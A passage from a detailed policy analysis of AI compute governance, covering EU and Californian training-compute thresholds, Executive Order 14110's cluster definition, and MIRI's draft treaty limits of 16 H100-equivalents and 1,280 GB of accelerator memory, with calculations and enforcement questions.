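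The largest exclusion is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, so developers can still use the method Harned described to stay under the EU's limit. Lawfare suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but concedes that it could be hard to trace. Neither way of measuring compute solves this problem, because another company may have trained the teacher years earlier.

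### Checking what developers report

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was just over 10^25.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to estimate training compute from both the hardware and the model. Their study presents their own views, not the position of the JRC or the Commission. They prefer the hardware method as the main one because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. Developers would use the hardware's peak speed for the number format in each phase of training. If chips ran FP16 training and FP8 inference at the same time and developers could not separate the two, they would use the faster FP8 figure, which might overstate the total.

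The study's annex recommends using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is twice their product divided by their sum, as the final figure. This seems a poor choice for enforcement because it gives more weight to the lower estimate. If a developer reported 1.8 × 10^25 from its hardware and 6 × 10^24 from its model, the harmonic mean would be 9 × 10^24, below the EU's limit, although the ordinary average would be 1.2 × 10^25. Taking the higher estimate would remove the incentive to understate one of them.

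A regulator could also compare the estimates to look for false reports. Honest estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The developer in the example above, with a gap of a factor of three, would fall in between. A regulator could ask for the figures behind each estimate, or make its own estimate from the electricity used in training. These checks would not catch a developer that invented a consistent set of figures.

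Cloud companies' billing records could provide a better check, because they would give the regulator an upper bound on the size of a run without relying on the developer. This check works less well when the developer owns the data centre or splits the work between several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate or cloud companies to volunteer the data.

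Finding undeclared runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions in the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

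The remaining suggestion is to keep a map of large clusters and their owners, based on public announcements and mandatory reports. Biden's executive order required such reports for clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Training a very large model requires many chips, so a regulator with this map would know whom to ask about undeclared runs.

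## Compute limits on clusters of chips

Biden's executive order and MIRI's draft treaty both set a cluster speed above which owners must declare their chips, but the order's limit was about 6,300 times as high. American officials wanted to know about the few sites that could train the largest models, while MIRI wants to monitor every cluster that could finish a prohibited training run in a practical amount of time. The two texts also define a cluster differently, so the same chips can be one cluster under MIRI's draft and several under the order.

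### The executive order and the Commerce proposal

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The rule applied to machines in a single data centre with a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The machines also had to be connected "transitively" by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), meaning that a chain of such links ran between any two of them.

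These figures were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them and keep them current. A separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies used the same definition. Under that provision, a training run counted as potentially dangerous only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of this kind. Harned points out that advances in training across several sites could therefore have put some very large runs outside the rules.

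In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a new definition in the Federal Register (2024). It kept 10^20 operations per second but raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s, without explaining why, and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. The higher link speed would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have added groups of data centres with fast links between them. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, also dropped that condition but kept the order's link speed of 100 Gbit/s.

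Commerce also clarified that a cluster's speed had to exclude sparsity and that one multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. The order had left both points open, and each could change the calculated speed by a factor of two.

The difference would have affected few companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits on models and clusters, all of them large technology firms. Each quarter, they would have had to notify the department of any models or clusters above the limits that they planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal never became a rule. After President Trump revoked the executive order, a later order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

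### MIRI's definition of a cluster

The order covered chips only if they met all three of its conditions. Under MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if their links add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together.

The difference matters most for chips that share a building but have slow connections or none. Suppose a data centre rents space to 20 companies, each with one H100. MIRI's draft treats these chips as a cluster because they are in the same place. The order would not have counted even 200,000 such chips as a cluster unless fast networking connected them.

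All three link speeds are far below the 7,200 Gbit/s of the H100's NVLink, so the limits only matter for links between machines. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because almost no connection outside a data centre is that fast. That reason applies to a single connection, but MIRI's draft adds up all the links between machines. On a literal reading, 26 machines in different cities, each with an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection, could together exceed the limit. A limit on each link would fit MIRI's reasoning better, and little would be lost, since chips that work together count as a cluster anyway.

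The draft's examples of what it would cover include NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips that amounts to about 182 H100-equivalents, or 11 times the limit. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is another example, at about 290 H100-equivalents based on the Ascend 910C's speed. The draft would also cover every supercomputer, as well as three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, because they add up to 24 H100-equivalents.

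H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so an owner could easily have exactly 16 by using two servers. The draft is unclear about whether it covers a cluster of this size. Its definition covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, but Article V describes exempt chips as having a capacity of less than 16. The draft should resolve this, for instance by exempting clusters of "16 or fewer".

Owners of covered clusters would have to do much more than the order required. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to register each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, and move it to a declared site if it was not already there. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A large data centre could stay in place under private ownership, with monitoring. A small cluster might have to move into a larger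 data centre, where its owner could keep using it remotely.

### Converting 10^20 operations per second into H100s

At 990 TFLOP/s each, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in FP16:

10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

The larger limit is about 6,300 times the smaller limit of 16 H100s. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for that many, the chips in a cluster at the larger limit would have cost over $3 billion.

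The order, however, did not specify a number format. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8, so about 50,500 reach the limit, and the ratio falls to about 3,200. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the faster figure. The uncertainty is larger with newer chips. The limit is equivalent to 20,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s in FP8 but only about 6,700 in FP4, and officials would have had to decide whether FP4 speed counts as speed "for training AI".

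Other proposals fall between these two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that three limit the speed of clusters. Besides MIRI's, these are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both require a licence for clusters above one speed and prohibit those above a higher one.

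| Rule or proposal | Limit | H100s needed in FP16 | H100s needed in FP8 | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 | Registration and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 per second | 101 | 51 | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 per second | 1,010 | 505 | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 per second | 10,100 | 5,050 | Prohibition |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 per second | 101,000 | 50,500 | Prohibition |
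| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 per second | 101,000 | 50,500 | Report to the government |

Aguirre would prohibit clusters at the same computing speed at which the American government only asked for a report. MIRI's draft lets large clusters operate under inspection and relies on its limits on training runs to control how their owners use them.

In early 2026, American officials drafted an export rule that set sizes in units of a newer chip, the NVIDIA GB300. The rule would have tied licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity, with a lowest tier of up to 1,000 GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. A thousand GB300s are about 2,500 H100-equivalents at FP8 speed, or 3,800 by the chip's highest TPP, so even the lowest tier would have allowed at least 150 times MIRI's limit. The government withdrew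 the draft in March.

### Why 16?

MIRI gives several reasons for its limit, starting with time. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^24. A cluster below the limit should therefore be too slow to reach 10^24 in any practical length of time. MIRI assumes that the owner trains in FP8 at 50% utilisation, which it calls realistic but optimistic, so 16 H100s perform:

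16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate the chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in two years. In FP16 they are half as fast, so the times double to 14.6 days and four years.

Utilisation matters as much as the number format. At 20% utilisation, the low end of Erben and colleagues' range for language models, the same cluster would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP in FP8 and ten years in FP16. At 60%, it would take 20 months in FP8. MIRI's figure of two years is therefore near the fast end of the range, which is appropriate for a safety limit.

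Anyone with 16 H100s could do an unapproved training run of just over 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI accepts this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. It worries more about runs of 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same chips about two years, long enough that MIRI considers them "somewhat impractical".

The draft has a third limit, which MIRI leaves out of its case for 16. It prohibits anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers had released many of them for download, so the treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much people improved them. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days in FP8. A run of that length is long but practical, and it would start from a model far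 stronger than a newly trained one.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach each limit in FP8 at 50% utilisation. In FP16, all the times double.

| H100s | 10^22 (approval needed) | 10^23 (older models) | 10^24 (new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
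| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

These times are based on the chips' combined speed and don't account for whether the model would fit in their memory, which the limit that MIRI added in 2026 covers.

MIRI's next reason is that the limit would affect few private individuals. Very few people own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. Hobbyists are more likely to own desktop graphics cards. One contributor to the treaty's online material expects the treaty to cover the fastest of these, and puts many of them within a factor of three of data-centre chips. Someone would need 49 cards with a third of an H100's speed to exceed the limit.

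The last reason concerns enforcement. MIRI thinks inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. It calls its own limit "likely to be challenging" to enforce, and says it chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even harder. MIRI was therefore weighing the difficulty of finding small clusters against the time calculation, which favours a low limit.

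### Sixteen, eight or sixty-four

MIRI based its limit of 16 H100s on rough judgements. In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argued that this was too low, since the largest training runs at the time had caused no catastrophe. Those runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform. He suggested allowing about 64 H100s, so that training a model as capable as the best existing ones would take around 50 years, assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten.

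MIRI's number and the commenter's fit the same formula:

N = F ÷ (A × T × H × U)

N is the largest number of chips to allow, F is the compute of the run that the rule should prevent, and A is the factor by which better algorithms reduce that compute. T is the time, in seconds, that the run should take. H and U are the chip's peak speed and utilisation, as before.

| | Commenter | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
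| F | 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
| A | 10 | 1 |
| T | 50 years | 2 years |
| H | 10^15 (FP16, rounded) | 1.979 × 10^15 (FP8) |
| U | 50% | 50% |
| N | about 64 | 16 |

MIRI checked that 16 gave a reasonable time, rather than deriving 16 from a target of two years. One of its researchers replied that most of the disagreement with the commenter came from the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. He also recommended using the FP8 speed, because developers were starting to train in FP8. Using that speed would by itself cut the commenter's figure from 64 to 32.

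The commenter's factor of ten for algorithms is also low for a 50-year period, as another participant pointed out. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as the estimates in the law-journal article suggest, they would give a tenfold gain in about two and a half years. MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that produces these gains, so progress might be far slower under the treaty, but nobody knows by how much.

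MIRI's number also seems sensitive to its assumptions. The draft says the halt might last for decades. If an unmonitored cluster had to take 50 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the formula would allow less than one H100. With the commenter's assumptions about compute and algorithms but MIRI's two years and FP8 speed, it would allow about 800. The number of chips therefore depends mainly on which training runs are dangerous and how long the limit should delay them, while the H100's specifications change it by a factor of two at most.

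MIRI's best defence is that its draft does not rely on the cluster limit alone. MIRI chose 10^24 because it expects models below that level to be safe with current algorithms, so someone who crossed it after two years might not have built anything dangerous. The draft also forbids using unmonitored chips for prohibited training, and asks governments to watch for sales of chips that could form new clusters. The commenter's argument has a bigger gap, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of what developers could do with the same compute and better algorithms.

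The book that inspired the treaty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a lower threshold, with monitoring for anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. On the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* argues that a limit set too high could mean that everyone dies, whereas one set too low would hold back a few people's interesting projects. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, and few individuals own that many.

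This argument supports caution, but it doesn't justify a limit of eight chips in particular, because it would support a limit of four or two equally well. It also depends on a particular view of what superintelligence would do. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller would give more weight to the research that a low limit prevents.

A footnote to the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledges the difference. It calls the book's figure clearly safe and says that twice as many chips are "likely still safe for some time yet". The draft treaty says the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double all the times in MIRI's calculation. The treaty's technical body would review the limit, and its head could lower it immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China,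 approved it.

### The smallest cluster that inspectors could find

A legal limit of 16 chips only helps if someone can find clusters that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate how small a cluster can be before enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that already exist. They expect the first two to remain reasonably effective as the limit falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and only a few companies can make advanced chips. Finding existing chips gets much harder, because small sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

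Researchers have concluded that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts of power. Below that size, detection gets worse quickly, partly because there are many more candidate sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100s use.

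The figure of 10,000 is 625 times MIRI's limit. Using FP8, a site of that size could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the amount the treaty prohibits, in little more than a day. If governments could find only sites larger than this, MIRI's limit on speed would barely slow a government that secretly broke the treaty.

The evidence for 10,000 is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. It identified every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four that were smaller. Four is too few to show at what size detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. MIRI also guesses in its draft that intelligence services could find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it gives no measurements. On the other hand, the estimate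 assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

MIRI never expected satellites to find clusters of 16 chips. It would leave the smaller clusters to each country's own authorities, who could require owners to report them, check chip distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing a chip's owner doesn't establish where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many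 of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the H100, they would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

How low the limit can go therefore depends on who is being checked. A government that wants the treaty to work could plausibly use sales records and mandatory reports to enforce a limit of 16 chips on companies and individuals. These records would not reassure other countries if the government itself were breaking the rules, because it would be collecting them. MIRI recognises this problem and would add intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections. The lowest limit that could be reliably enforced on a rival government, though, is probably closer to 10,000 chips than to 16.

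The problem could shrink over time. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to find the existing stock only once, when the treaty took effect. MIRI also considers introducing the limit in stages, starting with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next 30. Governments could then start with the sites they can find and reach smaller ones as their methods improve. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent, since it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, MIRI is concerned that a slower schedule would give governments more time to set up secret data centres, and its draft keeps the single deadline of 120 days.

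## Accelerator memory as a second test for clusters

Since April 2026, MIRI's definition has allowed 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which by the usual accounting is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. The limit is easy to apply to data-centre chips but much harder to apply to computers whose graphics processor shares the main memory. On a literal reading, a school might have to register its laptops.

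### What training keeps in memory

A chip running a finished model mostly needs memory for the model's parameters, also called weights. Training needs memory for several more numbers per parameter, including a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter increased slightly. The chips calculate the gradients by working backwards through the model, and an algorithm called an optimiser uses them to adjust the parameters.

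Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). It uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter.

Developers usually do most of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format because chips are faster at it. Many adjustments to the parameters are too small to register in 16 bits, so the optimiser keeps its own copy of the parameters, along with its two averages, in FP32. Developers call this mixed-precision training. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ZeRO* that it needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter with Adam. The last column applies this figure to a model with 80 billion parameters.

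| Values | Format | Bytes per parameter | 80 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameters | FP16 | 2 | 160 GB |
| Gradients | FP16 | 2 | 160 GB |
| Optimiser's copy of the parameters | FP32 | 4 | 320 GB |
| Momentum | FP32 | 4 | 320 GB |
| Variance | FP32 | 4 | 320 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 1,280 GB |

A model that needs 160 GB to run in FP16 needs eight times as much, 1,280 GB, to train. The optimiser's values take up three quarters of that training memory.

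Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, still uses this count and gets 1,120 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. In the simplest way of training on several chips, each chip holds a full copy of all the values, so each would need 1,120 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides the values among the chips, so with eight chips each holds 140 GB. A cluster's combined memory, which MIRI's rule limits, therefore determines how large a model it can train.

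About 80 billion parameters would fill 1,280 GB, leaving no room for anything else. Chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of each prediction, until they have calculated the gradients. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the values in the table take up 24 GB and the activations about 60 GB when training on 32 texts at a time. Recalculating some activations when needed, instead of storing them all, cut activation memory to about 8 GB but required 33% more computation.

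Activations take up a smaller share of memory in larger models. With the same technique, a model with 100 billion parameters needs around 60 GB for them, less than 4% of the 1,600 GB its other values take up. With long texts, however, activations and temporary values can need as much memory as everything in the table combined, according to DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, the documentation for a library of training software. In that case, 1,280 GB would be enough for only 40 billion parameters. Some memory also goes unused. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training programs run out of memory with more than 30% still free, because the free space was in scattered pieces.

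The figure of 16 bytes per parameter also depends on number formats. DeepSpeed counts gradients in FP32, which raises the total to 18 bytes and lowers the largest model that fits to 71 billion parameters. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that training software differs in which values it keeps in 32 bits. If a developer kept Adam's averages in FP32 but stored the parameters and gradients only in a 16-bit format, the total would be 12 bytes, and 107 billion parameters would fit. These differences don't make the limit harder to enforce, because MIRI set it in gigabytes, not parameters. But the limit corresponds only roughly to 80 billion parameters, since the largest model that fits could be half that size or about a third larger.

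For H100s, the memory limit adds nothing to the speed limit, because a cluster of them crosses both at the same size. Training time would also constrain 16 H100s long before memory did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, judging by its size and training compute. At the same ratio, training a model with 80 billion parameters would take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or three years on 16 H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilisation. The memory limit therefore only matters for hardware that has more memory relative to its speed than the H100.

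### Speed or memory

MIRI rated speed above memory in 2025, and its draft treaty did not use memory to decide which clusters had to be in monitored facilities. However, Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let the treaty's technical body cap the memory bandwidth of chips in those facilities, to help inspectors distinguish the permitted running of models from prohibited training.

In MIRI's April announcement, MIRI researcher Robi Rahman changed the definition of a covered chip cluster, which had mentioned only computing capacity. It now applies to chips with "computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". From a review of published experiments and his own simulations, Rahman concluded that a limit on computing capacity alone misses hardware with a lot of memory, and that adding a memory limit makes violations more expensive and easier to detect.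 The simulations extrapolate to larger scales than anyone has tried, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends the memory limit alongside other safeguards, including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. In the notes to its current draft, MIRI still ranks operations per second as more important than memory, and presents the memory limit as a way to prevent secret training across many sites.

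Under the new definition, a cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit. The owner of 20 H100 PCIe cards did not have to register them under the old definition but now has to, because the cards hold 1,600 GB of memory. The largest set that can go unregistered falls from 20 PCIe cards to 16, and from 18 H100 NVLs to 13.

The amendment would have weakened the rule if it had used "and" instead of "or". Twenty chips with the H100's speed and half its memory would exceed the speed limit but hold only 800 GB. The 2025 draft covered such a cluster, but a rule that required exceeding both limits would not.

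The definition applies the two limits separately. A cluster with 15 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,200 GB of memory is just below each limit, and its owner has no more duties than someone with a single chip. A formula that added together the cluster's shares of each limit would treat it more strictly, but it would be harder to explain and would require a judgement about how much memory is equivalent to a given amount of speed.

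One clear advantage of memory as a measure is that a chip's capacity is the same in every number format, so the ambiguity over chips like NVIDIA's B300 does not arise. Capacity also does not depend on utilisation, and an inspector can read it from the datasheet and confirm it with ordinary software.

The phrase "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" in the new wording is clumsy because it compares gigabytes with a unit of speed, operations per second. The definition resolves this by giving the total memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 GB. Putting that number in the rule itself would be simpler and would also prevent confusion with the 94 GB version of the H100.

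The limit also applies to people who only run models. In FP16, 1,280 GB can hold 640 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB in FP16 but 1,000 GB in FP8, so whether the owner has to register could depend on the format they run it in. Registration wouldn't stop people from using existing models, but it could force the owners of small clusters to move them. MIRI's announcement does not discuss this drawback of the amendment.

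### Versions with and without the memory limit

The full text of the draft agreement now includes the memory limit, but several other versions that MIRI or its allies have published do not. In June 2026, the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It still had a limit on speed alone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published a month after the announcement, and the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* both give the limit as 16 H100-equivalents and do not mention memory. The conference version leaves out the text of the agreement and refers readers to the full paper.

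Whether a cluster is covered can therefore depend on the version. Ten H200s, for example, hold 1,410 GB, so they are covered in the full text but not in the version on the book's website.

The full text is not entirely consistent either. Article II contains the new definition, but Article V, which sets out owners' duties, still describes a covered cluster as chips "with capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents" and exempt chips as having less. A lawyer would probably apply the memory limit anyway, because Article V refers back to the definition in Article II. MIRI's explanation of why it chose 16 is also unchanged and includes no calculation for 1,280 GB like the one for speed.

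MIRI also changed the H100's speed in the full text, from 990 TFLOP/s to 989, and its TPP from 15,840 to 15,824. This small change affects the most likely borderline case, a pair of ordinary eight-chip H100 servers. The H100 SXM's unrounded speed is 989.5 TFLOP/s, so 16 of them reach 15,832 TFLOP/s, which was just under the old limit of 15,840 and is just over the new one of 15,824. On a strict reading of the numbers, the two servers are now a covered cluster, even though they have exactly 16 H100s and exactly 1,280 GB of memory. MIRI almost certainly didn't intend this and could fix it by rounding up.

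### High-bandwidth memory or any accelerator memory

In the announcement, Rahman's explanation refers to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory", while the definition refers to "accelerator memory". The full text also uses "accelerator memory" but doesn't define it.

Most data-centre accelerators, including the H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Desktop graphics cards mostly use another type, GDDR, in separate chips around the processor. In some computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share a single pool of memory. A limit that counts only HBM excludes GDDR and shared memory, while one that counts all accelerator memory probably includes both.

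The wider reading is the natural one because the definition is the operative text. It also fits the purpose better, since a gigabyte of GDDR holds as many parameters as a gigabyte of HBM, although the processor takes longer to read it. A rule that named HBM would go out of date if manufacturers adopted a different technology.

The table shows how many of each device are needed to exceed 1,280 GB under the wider reading. Under the narrower reading, only the H100s would count.

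| Device | Type of memory | Memory per device | Devices needed to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | HBM | 80 GB | 17 |
| Desktop graphics card | GDDR | 24 GB | 54 |
| Apple Mac Studio | Shared | 256 GB | 6 |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest version | Shared | 512 GB | 3 |
| Laptop | Shared | 16 GB | 81 |

The choice makes little difference for desktop graphics cards. For cards with a third of an H100's speed, the speed limit applies first, at 49 cards. Cards with 32 GB would reach the memory limit sooner, at 41, but hardly any hobbyists own that many.

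### Computers with shared memory

Desktop machines with a lot of shared memory are a harder case. In August, Apple (2026) announced a new Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of what it calls unified memory and advertised it for running AI models locally. According to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026), Apple planned to release the 512 GB version in late October at a price well above $10,000. Apple had stopped selling the previous 512 GB model in March because of a shortage of memory chips.

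Three of these machines hold 1,536 GB, which is over the memory limit. They would exceed the speed limit only if each were more than five times as fast as an H100. Whether the owner has to register them therefore depends on whether shared memory counts.

MIRI's definitions appear to cover Apple's machines. Article II lists graphics processors among AI chips and includes hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. Apple's machines easily qualify because Apple sells them for AI. However, MIRI says that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely, so negotiators could still exclude them. The three machines would not need to be connected to count as a cluster, only on the same site.

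This weakens MIRI's argument that almost nobody would cross its limit by accident. A Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory costs $11,219, according to the University of Michigan Tech Shop's *Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*. Six would exceed the memory limit and cost about $67,000, or 13% of the price of 16 H100s. A film studio or a university department could plausibly own six.

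The definition could also cover groups of laptops. Many laptops have a graphics processor that shares the main memory, and many newer ones also have a small AI processor, another type of chip that Article II lists. Eighty-one laptops with 16 GB each hold 1,296 GB, so if they were in one school, they would meet the definition of a covered cluster by memory. To exceed the speed limit, each would need about a fifth of an H100's speed. In its summary, MIRI says the limits are designed to exclude "most household and personal use". Read literally, the memory limit would include many offices and schools, more than inspectors could monitor.

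It is also hard to decide how much of a shared memory pool to count. The operating system and other programs need some of it, so the graphics processor can't use all 512 GB. But owners can often change the graphics processor's share in software, so that share is a poor basis for a legal limit. Counting the whole pool overstates the memory available for AI, but an inspector can check the pool's total size.

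MIRI could avoid covering ordinary computers by ignoring chips below a minimum speed. A threshold of a few per cent of an H100's speed would probably exempt most laptops while still counting powerful desktop machines. Alternatively, it could count only memory above a minimum bandwidth. The American export rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) already limits "total DRAM bandwidth", which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains as the combined rate at which data moves between the chip and its dynamic random access memory (DRAM). The same test works for HBM, GDDR and the shared memory in laptops, because all three are types of DRAM.

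Either threshold has a drawback. MIRI added the memory limit to cover relatively slow hardware with a lot of memory, and a minimum speed would exempt some of that hardware. A minimum for each chip still seems better than exempting all shared memory, because it exempts the school's laptops without also exempting every large desktop machine. The right level would depend on measurements that MIRI has not published.

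### Memory outside the chip

A server with AI chips also has main memory, which belongs to its ordinary processor, and drives for long-term storage. The natural reading of "accelerator memory" excludes both. A careless reader could confuse storage with memory in the computer shop's listing, which gives 4 TB for the drive and 256 GB for the memory, but only the 256 GB would count.

There are good reasons to leave out main memory. The H100 reads its own memory about 26 times as fast as it can exchange data with the rest of the server over PCIe. Because of this bottleneck, Rajbhandari and colleagues designed their method to avoid keeping a model's parameters and optimiser values in main memory. They cite earlier work in which moving data between main memory and the accelerator took up to half of the training time. Nearly every server also has main memory, whatever its purpose, so counting it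 would penalise owners for hardware that has little to do with AI.

Counting only accelerator memory is awkward for machines with shared memory. In a Mac Studio, the main processor and the graphics processor use the same memory, so all of it would count. In a server with separate processors, only the accelerator's memory would count. A rule based on bandwidth would treat both designs the same way, because it would depend on how quickly the AI chip can read the memory, not on which processor the memory belongs to.

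### Spare and broken chips

Data-centre operators keep spare chips to replace ones that fail. A spare chip in storage holds no model, but its memory would still count if it is at the same site as the others. An operator with two eight-chip H100 servers and one spare H100 has 1,360 GB of memory and 17 H100-equivalents, so the spare brings the cluster over both limits. A distributor with 17 new H100s still in their boxes would also exceed both limits.

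Under Article V, inspectors treat broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Owners need permission to salvage or resell parts from these chips, including memory. This is strict, but otherwise inspectors would have to decide which faults are permanent, and a broken chip might work again after a repair.

The rule is simple to apply to spares because it covers all hardware in the building, whether or not it is switched on. Owners close to the limit therefore have to count their spares as carefully as their servers. Fewer spares would be enough to cross the limit if each had more memory than an H100.

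Negotiators would also have to define a gigabyte. Memory makers usually count one as 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a billion. An inspector who counted in billions of bytes would find about 1,374 GB in 16 H100s and conclude they exceed a limit based on those chips. MIRI could settle this by stating that the limit refers to the manufacturer's rated capacity.

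## Export rules that limit compute and memory bandwidth

MIRI tests a cluster's memory by its capacity. American export officials also found that a limit on computing speed missed important chips, but they added a limit on memory bandwidth rather than capacity. They did so only after NVIDIA had twice redesigned its chips for China to stay just inside the existing limits.

| Date | What officials limited | Figures | Closest chip |
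|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed and links to other chips, together | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | NVIDIA A100 |
| October 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | 4,800, or less for dense chips | NVIDIA A100 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | 2 GB/s per square millimetre | None |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, links or a combination | The H20's own values | NVIDIA H20 |
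| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, for lenient review | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | AMD MI325X |
| November 2026 | Computing power that data centres provide to Chinese companies | Total TPP of 12 million | None |

### The A100 and its links

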